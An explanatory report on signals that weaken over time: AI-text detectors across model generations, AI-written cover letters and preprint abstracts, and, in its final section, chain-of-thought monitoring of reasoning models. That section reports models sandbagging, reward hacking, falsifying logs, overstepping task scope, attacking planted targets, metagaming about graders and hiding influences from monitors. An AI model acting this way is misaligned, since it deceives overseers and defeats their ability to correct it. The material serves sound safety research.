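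Nakajima and Mizuno later gave version 3.3.2 of the detector a harder test, with 400 rewrites from each of their 23 model versions and 5,000 human abstracts. It wrongly flagged one human abstract, or 0.02%. It missed about 32% of the rewrites on average, from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. The company retired this version at the end of September 2026, and these figures may not hold for its successor.

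Both studies tested Pangram with similar prompts, but one found near-perfect recall on older models and the other found that it missed about a third of rewrites. A single accuracy figure for a detector is therefore of little use to a journal unless the test used the models, prompts and kind of text that the journal expects in its submissions.

Pangram's verdicts also don't work as a rating of the rewrites' quality. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how faithfully each rewrite kept the content of the original abstract. Pangram missed Muse-Glimmer's rewrites most often, and these preserved the most numbers, 90.4% on average, and tied for the greatest similarity in meaning. It missed GPT-5's rewrites least often, and these had the lowest similarity. A rewrite that stays close to a human original may contain more human wording, and two models don't establish a pattern. But some of the rewrites contained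 serious errors. In the sample that the researchers read by hand, one described a titration procedure missing from the original, and another dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. Readers need to compare a rewrite with its source to find such errors, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Whether newer models are harder to detect

There is only weak evidence that detection gets steadily harder as models improve. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram, a version's release date had no statistically significant relationship with the share of rewrites missed. Tolstykh and colleagues found that their detectors did better on newer models. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 for each year later a model was released. They attribute the rise to model size, because the oldest models in their data were also the smallest.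 Detectors scored between 0.29 and 0.50 on small open models and between 0.83 and 0.90 on leading commercial ones.

Tolstykh and colleagues also tested a detector on a model after removing all of its developer's models from the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, recall for a Mistral model fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%, and results for DeepSeek and Llama models changed even less. However, the training data still covered dozens of other models, including some from the same period. The DeepSeek model was a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and other Qwen models remained in the training data. The experiment shows that a detector trained on many models can handle an unfamiliar developer, but it does not test an unfamiliar generation of models, so it does not contradict the collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

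Other detectors look for statistical regularities in how machines choose words instead of learning a particular model's vocabulary. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to calculate the probability of each word given the words before it. They treat the sequence of probabilities as a signal and analyse how it fluctuates at different scales, expecting human writing to be more irregular. They trained the detector on text from older models and tested it on text from successive versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

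For GPT-4o, a random machine text scored higher than a random human one about 85% of the time, and this figure changed by at most 0.9 points between versions. It changed by at most about 7 points for Claude and 9 for Gemini, but the figure for an older OpenAI detector changed by 55 points across the Gemini versions.

But a stable detector can still be too inaccurate to use. On a separate benchmark, the same detector caught only 7.8% of machine texts when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of human texts. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on more varied data from known models, including deliberately altered texts. This version ranked machine text above human text 98% of the time on that benchmark, up from 84%, but its score on GPT-4o, which was new to it, fell slightly to 81%.

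The versions in that test also came from within single generations of models, where trained detectors often hold up too. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars, another detector based on word probabilities, across several generations. Its recall on their abstracts was always low, but it rose from 14.9% for Llama 3.1 to 20.1% for Llama 3.3 and 30.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, then fell to 0.5% for Muse-Glimmer. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 9.4% for the last version of GPT-4o to zero for GPT-5. Statistical detectors can fail at the same generation boundaries as trained ones, even after their recall has risen across earlier models.

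### Adapting a detector without labels

Detectors can be retrained on a new model's text only after the model is released, so Ren and colleagues tried to adapt them using the texts that people submit for checking. Suppose an editor has 1,000 abstracts known to be written by people and 1,000 new ones of unknown origin. The detector looks for a rule that accepts all the known human abstracts and flags as many of the unknown ones as possible. The rule tends to accept human abstracts in the unknown set because they resemble the known ones. Abstracts from a new model share that model's patterns, so the rule can separate them as a group even though nobody has labelled any of them.

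Adapting the detectors worked well on new models. An ordinary detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while the adapted detectors did about as well as one trained on gpt-oss-120b itself. Adaptation also helped with disguised text. After three rounds in which Claude Code wrote new disguises, the adapted detector caught 99% of the machine-written sentences and the ordinary one caught 49.2%.

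The reported accuracies imply that both detectors also flagged about 10% of the human sentences in that last round. A sentence is much harder to judge than an abstract, but a journal would need a far lower false-positive rate before it could accuse anyone. The method also needs a batch containing enough text from the new model, and someone could try to corrupt the batch by submitting misleading texts.

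Verified human writing is harder to obtain than machine text. A tester can generate as much text as needed from a new model, but it is hard to be sure that a person wrote an abstract without help if it dates from after 2022. To test the effect of outdated human examples, Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on human writing from 2010. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. The adapted version, which used known machine text and an unlabelled mixture from each test year, kept wrongly flagging about 10%, but it missed more machine text. Paying people to write under supervision would provide fresh human examples, but their writing may differ from what a journal receives.

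No amount of retraining helps if machine and human writing become the same. Ren and colleagues give the limit as

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of human and machine texts that a detector classifies correctly. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.4, no detector can exceed 70% balanced accuracy. When Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from the same model that wrote the test text, balanced accuracy was almost always above 89%, even for single sentences, which implies a distance of at least 0.78. The models they tested included GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so ordinary machine-written abstracts were still far from indistinguishable from human ones.

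## Polished writing as a sign of careful work

An editor who doesn't know whether a model helped with a manuscript may still take polished prose as a sign of careful research, and employers often read cover letters the same way. Polish used to take effort, and people who made that effort tended to be careful in other ways too, though it proves nothing about an experiment or a programmer's skill. Language models now let everyone produce polished prose with little effort. This signal changed because writers acquired a new tool, not because a developer replaced one version of a model with another.

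### Why a signal has to cost something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a difficult action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find a degree easier to complete, they will be the ones who get it. Employers can then identify them by their degrees, even if they learned nothing useful. For this to work, the action must be harder for a poor candidate than for a good one, and the reward must make it worthwhile only for the good one.

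In an example with invented numbers, 100 freelancers apply for jobs and half are good workers. Employers prefer letters tailored to the job, so sending one instead of a standard letter gives an applicant a better chance of work, and that improvement is worth $10 to them.

| | Good worker | Poor worker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending a tailored letter | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of writing it by hand | $4 | $15 |
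| Cost of writing it with a language model | $0.10 | $0.10 |

A good worker gains $6 from tailoring a letter by hand, while a poor worker loses $5. Only good workers do it, so an employer who receives a tailored letter can be sure that a good worker sent it. When applicants use a model to tailor their letters, both kinds of worker gain $9.90, so all 100 applicants send tailored letters. The chance that a tailored letter comes from a good worker drops to 50%, the same as for an applicant picked at random.

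The signal starts to fail once a poor worker can tailor a letter for less than $10, so the cost doesn't have to reach zero. It weakens even if only some poor workers use the model. If 30 of the 50 do, employers receive 80 tailored letters, and 50 of those (63%) come from good workers. Employers can't tell which letters a model wrote, so the ones that good workers wrote by hand lose value too. This is concept shift, because a tailored letter is no longer as strong a sign of a good worker, and applicants who know employers look for tailored letters cause it.

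### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Two studies looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers from many countries apply with a price and a brief cover letter. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes the letter with one click, using the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

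Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They had a language model rate letters from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task. The other four were generic, such as clear English and relevant experience. They combined the points into

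signal = (18 / 28) × (2 × job-specific points + generic points)

which runs from 0 to 18. If a worker had sent almost the same text to another employer, they set the job-specific points to zero. A letter with full generic marks and no tailoring scores about 5.1, close to the average of 5.2 before the release of ChatGPT. Employers in that period paid for tailoring but placed no detectable value on the generic points. On this site, then, good English alone was not much of a signal even before language models.

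The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. The table compares that period with the months from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that raises the chance of hiring as much as one standard deviation more signal | $26 | $15 |
| Change in signal when the same worker spends twice as long, without the site's tool | +0.43 | +0.35 |
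| The same, with the site's tool | – | −0.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for three points more signal | +5 points | none |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a letter usually wrote a more tailored one, although doubling the time raised the tailoring score by less than half a point. Hired workers whose letters scored higher were also more likely to finish the job and earn five stars. The link between score and job outcome shrank by 41% once the researchers accounted for effort, which suggests that the letter was useful largely as evidence of effort.

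From March 2024, the signal no longer predicted a five-star result. The later figure comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Effort still predicted good results almost as well as before, but employers could no longer identify careful workers from their letters.

The letters varied more after the tool arrived, unlike those in the invented example, which all started to look alike. Letters written with the tool averaged 11.9, and the standard deviation of all scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6. Employers could tell letters apart more easily, but the differences had lost most of their value as a signal. The average score also kept rising after the tool arrived. Galdin and Silbert note that improvements to the tool or wider use of AI could explain this, so the data can't separate the effect of a model update from that of wider use.

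They also simulated a market without letters. They fitted a mathematical model to the period before ChatGPT, assuming that abler workers find it easier to write a good letter. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the worker's price and effort. When simulated workers competed on price alone, employers hired the ablest fifth 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they couldn't easily win by charging less. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset the employers' loss of able workers.

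These percentages depend on Spence's theory being right, because the researchers inferred ability from the behaviour that the theory predicts. They also describe an extreme case in which letters carry no information, whereas employers still gave letters some weight in 2024.

### A tool that only some workers received

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) compares how the letters of workers with and without access to the tool changed. It covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

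Their measure of tailoring is the overlap in words between the letter and the job post. Each word receives a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. This turns the post and the letter into two lists of weights, p and b, and

tailoring = (p · b) / (|p| × |b|)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. For example, in an invented three-word vocabulary, a job post with weights (2, 1, 0) and a letter with weights (1, 0, 2) score 2 / (√5 × √5), or 0.4. A letter can score high just by repeating the job post. One letter written with the tool began by restating the employer's request and scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the tool.

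Access to the tool raised tailoring by 19%, and using it raised tailoring by an estimated 161%. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

The study's main result is that the coefficient connecting tailoring with callbacks, in which an employer starts a private conversation with an applicant, fell by 52% after the tool arrived. Before then, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was about 0.49 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the advantage was about 0.24 points. Roughly 7% of applications got a callback, so tailoring was a weak signal even before the tool. The connection between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

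As in the invented example, letters written without the tool lost value too. The coefficient fell by 36% for those letters and by 70% for letters written with the tool. Applicants may have used ChatGPT for some of the letters written without the tool, but the researchers couldn't observe this. Employers who had hired someone on the site before the tool arrived gave tailoring 51% less weight, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. Other employers gave it 29% less.

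The evidence that the tool improved the letters is stronger than the evidence that it caused employers to discount them. The first result comes from comparing workers with and without access to the tool. Every employer received the new letters, so the second comes from comparing the market before and after the tool's release. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only five weeks earlier, could also have contributed to that change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of the signal began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the tool arrived.

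The two studies cover the same site, the same tool and overlapping periods, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their agreement does show that the decline doesn't depend on how tailoring is measured. They differ more on the consequences. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, whereas the simulation predicts lower wages and less able hires. Both results could hold if letters lost only part of their value in 2023, or if the market needed longer to adjust. A stable completion rate also doesn't show how able the workers were.

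Cui and colleagues also measured how long workers took to apply after clicking on the tool. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. But in Galdin and Silbert's sample, where the measured time starts at the first click on the job post, letters written with the tool had lower signal scores when workers took longer. One explanation is that employers notice something in an edited letter that the automatic score doesn't measure. Workers may also spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, where they would have a better chance whatever they wrote.

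### Preprints with complex abstracts

On Freelancer.com, the researchers could see who had clicked on the tool and how long each letter took. Nobody has such records for scientific writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues therefore had to infer the use of language models from the text. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

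To learn what machine-written abstracts look like, the researchers took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. From the word frequencies in the human and the rewritten sentences, they could calculate the probability of any new sentence if a person had written it (P) and if the model had (Q). For each later abstract, they then found the share α of machine-written sentences that maximises

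Σ ln((1 − α) × P + α × Q)

where the sum runs over the abstract's sentences. If every sentence fits the model's word frequencies much better than the human ones, the estimate is close to 1. They counted a preprint as assisted if α was above 0.1.

They measured the complexity of an abstract by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard readability formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

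An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. Adding five words per sentence would raise the score by only 5 points, but adding 0.2 syllables per word would raise it by 17, so the measure mostly reflects vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues found a much weaker difference between assisted and unassisted papers when they used sentence length alone.

The study used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for a preprint's quality. This part covers only the preprints posted since 2023, roughly a quarter of a million. Assisted abstracts were more complex on average. Complexity went with a higher chance of publication in unassisted papers, as earlier research had found, but with a lower chance in assisted ones.

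The table shows how the odds of publication change when complexity rises by 20 points, calculated from the study's rounded coefficients. The last two columns adjust for the month of posting and the field of research.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Unassisted, adjusted | Assisted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

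The adjustment matters most on arXiv, where the gap between the two kinds of paper shrinks from 24 points to 8. The difference between assisted and unassisted papers remains statistically significant in all three collections. But the adjusted coefficients for assisted papers are so close to zero that rounding could change them by a quarter or more. The evidence that complexity stopped being a good sign in assisted papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became a bad one.

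The researchers repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews even for rejected papers. The pattern was in the same direction but tiny. On a scale from 1 to 10, 20 more points of complexity went with a rating 0.10 higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 lower for assisted ones. The relationship also reversed between unassisted and assisted papers for syllables per word, participial clauses and promotional words.

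### Other explanations for the reversal

Costly signalling explains why complex prose would lose its value as a signal once it takes little effort to produce. It doesn't explain why complexity would become a bad sign. For that, something else must link the most complex AI-assisted abstracts to weaker papers. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research, but the data also fit other explanations.

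Publication is a proxy for quality. A paper posted in January 2023 had a year and a half to get through peer review before the study ended, while one posted in May 2024 had a month. If later papers were also more complex and more often written with AI assistance, some of the reversal would come from their having less time to be published, and adjusting for month and field does reduce it. Referees may also recognise and dislike a language model's style, and so reject more of the papers with conspicuously machine-written prose, even if the research was just as good. The ICLR ratings don't rule this out, because those reviewers also read the prose.

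The label "assisted" also covers very different amounts of help. A model may have corrected a few sentences in some of these papers and written the whole abstract in others. If a model's own prose is more complex, a high complexity score could simply mean that the authors left more of the writing to it. The reversal would then be evidence more about authors who hand over the whole task than about complex language.

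Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors who heavily revise a model's draft will usually escape detection. The study then counts their papers as unassisted, so the assisted group has too many authors who left the model's wording alone. If those authors are also less careful with their research, complex writing could look like a worse sign in assisted papers than it would if the researchers knew who had used a model.

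The researchers checked their detection method in several ways. Its estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. When they used Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5 to produce the machine-written examples, the new estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.53 and 0.58. The reversal appeared again, although they had to raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3. Anyone who repeats the study on newer preprints will need examples from newer models, because text detectors can fail when a new model arrives.

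An editor also doesn't know which manuscripts are assisted, so they can only judge complexity across all of them together. The opposite trends in assisted and unassisted manuscripts cancel out when about 31% of manuscripts are assisted with the unadjusted arXiv figures, or about half with the adjusted ones. This rough calculation ignores other differences between the two groups. Complexity is still a weak good sign overall below that share and a weak bad sign above it, so it could change from good to bad as more authors adopt the tools, even if the models stay the same.

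A model update could change it again. The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models were available, and Kusumegi and colleagues say that later studies need to test whether newer models strengthen, weaken or reverse the effects. If a new model wrote plainer abstracts, for example, a low complexity score might come to indicate heavy AI assistance.

### Language barriers and reputation

Judging care by polish was also unfair to some careful people. In the invented example, a good worker who writes in a second language might need $12 worth of effort to tailor a letter that would bring her only $10. She sends a standard letter instead, and employers take her for a poor worker. A language model corrects this mistake but also makes everyone else's letters uninformative.

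Some evidence of this benefit comes from science. After their first preprint with detected AI assistance, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than comparable authors with no detected use. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the increases were 89% and 46%.

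Names and institutions are only a rough guide to an author's first language. Authors may also start using a model when they already have several papers to finish, which would exaggerate the gains. Still, the larger increase among authors who probably write in a second language is what we would expect if the tools lower a language barrier.

The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers therefore had more to read and more reason to look for a shortcut, while the cover letter was becoming less useful for judging applicants.

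Many employers turned to work histories. Freelancer.com gives each worker a reputation score based on past jobs and reviews, and ranks applications by it. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the AI writing tool arrived, while the link with job offers did not change. A record of finished jobs is hard to fake with a language model, and in Galdin and Silbert's data a better reputation still predicted five-star results in 2024.

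But reputation is a poor substitute for the information in the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else an employer could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters had revealed. Reputation also can't help employers judge people who have never had a job on the site. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 21% between the two periods, while employers began to rely more on work histories.

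Cui and colleagues point out that other markets may have even less evidence than freelancing does to use in place of polished writing. Freelancers have public reviews that are easy to compare, but a school leaver applying to a university or for a first job does not. Scientists do have a track record, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may start to judge manuscripts by the authors' pedigree and institution. That would disadvantage researchers at little-known institutions, including many of those who gained most when writing in English became easier.

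## Written reasoning as a sign of misconduct or test awareness

The developer of a reasoning model can read what the model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually a second language model, searches this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to delete data without permission or fake a result.

A model's actions often don't show whether it is misbehaving. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous research skills may lack the skills, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, notes that the two are hard to tell apart from actions, but that the written reasoning may contain the plan to fail. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes manual checking as the only general defence so far against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward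 by a route the developer didn't intend. People are unlikely to keep up with this checking as models produce longer and more complicated work.

### What a remark about testing leaves out

Written reasoning is a proxy for whatever influenced the model's behaviour. A model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them, and it can also write "this may be a test" when that has no effect on what it does.

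OpenAI gave three of its models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly, though its written reasoning included none of the work that produced the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra wrote about the permitted scope of its task every time but still often went outside it. It also often wrote, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how far this suspicion affected Astra's actions. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their tasks, so a model that makes such a remark would not necessarily behave better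 in a real environment.

### How developers measure monitorability

Monitorability is a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can observe. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, which would require the text to reflect the model's whole computation. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Monitorability fails if the relevant information is missing or if the monitor can't understand it.

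OpenAI tests this by having one model do a task and a second model answer a question about what the first one did. Some tests plant something in the task, such as a hint, and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem that has few possible solutions, or whether its work has a property that the testers can check independently, such as a cheat in a piece of code. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI summarises the results with a metric called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. In its basic form this is

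g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

where the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The metric doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so a good score can go with a great many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, the monitor that scores 0.72 raises about 125 false alarms for each correct one.

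Tests with a planted hint also need runs without it, because a model may have chosen the hinted answer anyway. If the model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it, the hint accounts for 50 of those 70 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. Testers estimate each percentage from 30 runs, so a hint with no effect will appear, by chance, to have a positive one about half the time.

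This noise once caused a false alarm about monitorability, when the score on a sandbagging test seemed to fall during a large OpenAI training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was losing points for failing to find a motive behind ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under this method, the later part of the training run has too few real cases to report a score.

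Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a simpler method in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

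### Stated test awareness in successive models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether it behaves as developers and users intend. They also found that awareness of being tested affected how often the model misbehaved.

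*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports on an experimental stage of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to mention tests everywhere.

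The table shows these figures beside those in the Astra system card. Apollo ran its tests at two reasoning-effort settings, which OpenAI calls xhigh and max.

| Test | Model | Runs with stated test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests, 2025 study | o3, early in the training stage | 2% |
| | o3, late in the training stage | 20.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
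| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's deception tests, xhigh effort, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, max effort, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Figures are comparable only within the same test and setting, so the table can't show whether Astra is more aware of testing than o3 was. Within each pair, the newer model or later checkpoint mentions tests more often. Part of the rise in the coding simulation may come from correctly recognizing the simulation, since another model was inventing the tool results. A judge shown one real run and one simulated run chose Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

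Astra's test awareness makes its good results in the same tests weaker evidence. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and given the high rate of awareness, it does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

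A monitor that searched for fixed phrases would have missed part of the trend in o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found, after extensive manual reading, that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whoever might be grading or checking it. This change in meaning is concept shift within a single training run. They use the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards or oversight that exist outside the scenario. Metagaming became more common even in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

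### Less awareness or less mention

A later fall in the rate of such statements is ambiguous, because the rate is a product:

share of runs with a statement = share of runs with awareness × share of aware runs that mention it

In a hypothetical case, a model is aware of being tested in 40% of runs and mentions it in half of those, so mentions appear in 20% of all runs. After an update, they appear in 5%. The new model may be aware in only 10% of runs and still mention it in half of those, or it may still be aware in 40% and mention it in one-eighth of those.

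In a real example from o3's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version from late in capability training with the one OpenAI released after safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
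| Claiming to have solved an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

On the log test, the model nearly stopped falsifying the log and nearly stopped writing about oversight. It may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may still take the likely grader into account without writing about it. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these two possibilities when it published the figures. The second row shows that one round of training can make statements about oversight more common on some tests and less common on others, so an average over all tests could hide both changes.

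Testers can get some of the missing evidence from behaviour by running the same task with and without the features that make it look like a test. In the invented case, suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it is aware of being tested and 10% when it isn't. Removing those features would raise misconduct from 6.8% to 10% if the model is aware in 40% of runs, but only from 9.2% to 10% if it is aware in 10%. A larger change in behaviour would suggest awareness that the model had stopped mentioning. Testers would need roughly 1,200 runs of each version to detect even the larger rise reliably, and they would have to be sure they had changed nothing else about the task.

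The incentives in a test can also affect how often a model says it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a question-and-answer test in which they told o3 that it was being evaluated and, depending on the version, that a high or a low score would block its deployment. Statements of awareness increased during training only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform. Changing a test's stakes could therefore reduce these statements even if the model stays the same.

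Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity instead of its text. If a signal in that activity reliably accompanies statements of test awareness, they can look for the same signal in runs where the model doesn't mention being tested. Building such a detector requires examples where the model states its awareness, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using statements from current models to validate detection methods while models still make them.

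### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI added that the evidence of evasion came largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers instruct the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

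That qualification applies only to evasion, and OpenAI also measured lower monitorability when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, whether they read only the reasoning or saw everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces.

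On some tests the gap remained at equal length. In one set of health questions, planted information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently. Its final answers mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the influence even when the final answer disclosed it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write down its reasoning from its need to do so. OpenAI thinks both have declined in Astra. With written reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models could. Results from AISI suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to users.

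OpenAI measured how well models control their written reasoning by asking them to solve problems while following an instruction about that reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, had treated poor control as reassuring, but within two model releases Astra's results removed that reassurance.

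OpenAI doesn't know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the written reasoning directly, and quite confident that Astra's architecture is not the cause. If so, the signal weakened through distribution shift, as a by-product of greater ability, rather than because training optimised against it. Outside researchers still worry about the architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's looped Transformers, which process text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Several experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and now head of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide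 standard for monitorability.

The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In the simulated coding work, a monitor that judged the models' reasoning raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks and on 73 of Sol's. The reduction was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks where a model stated that it might be in a test, but this could not exclude tasks where a model was aware of the test and didn't say so. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may also have missed more of its misconduct. That would explain the whole drop only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misconduct was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol.

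Tests of models' actions suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But the LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The planted-target test doesn't settle the question, because a model that recognised the trap would also leave the target alone.

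### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work, should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Monitors may still read the reasoning and alert people, but their findings should not affect the reward.

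Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can remove the visible signs of misconduct without stopping the misconduct, an example of Goodhart's law. A developer who did this would see fewer flags and could easily mistake the drop for progress.

Withholding a model's reasoning from graders can reinforce cheating. Suppose a model solves 1,000 training tasks and cheats on 50 of them in a way that only the reasoning reveals. A grader without access to the reasoning would reward all 1,000, including the 50 where the model cheated. The developer then has to prevent the cheating another way, such as by fixing the tasks that allow it or building graders that recognise it from the model's actions. The developer also gives up a direct way to keep the reasoning readable if its vocabulary drifts, as o3's did.

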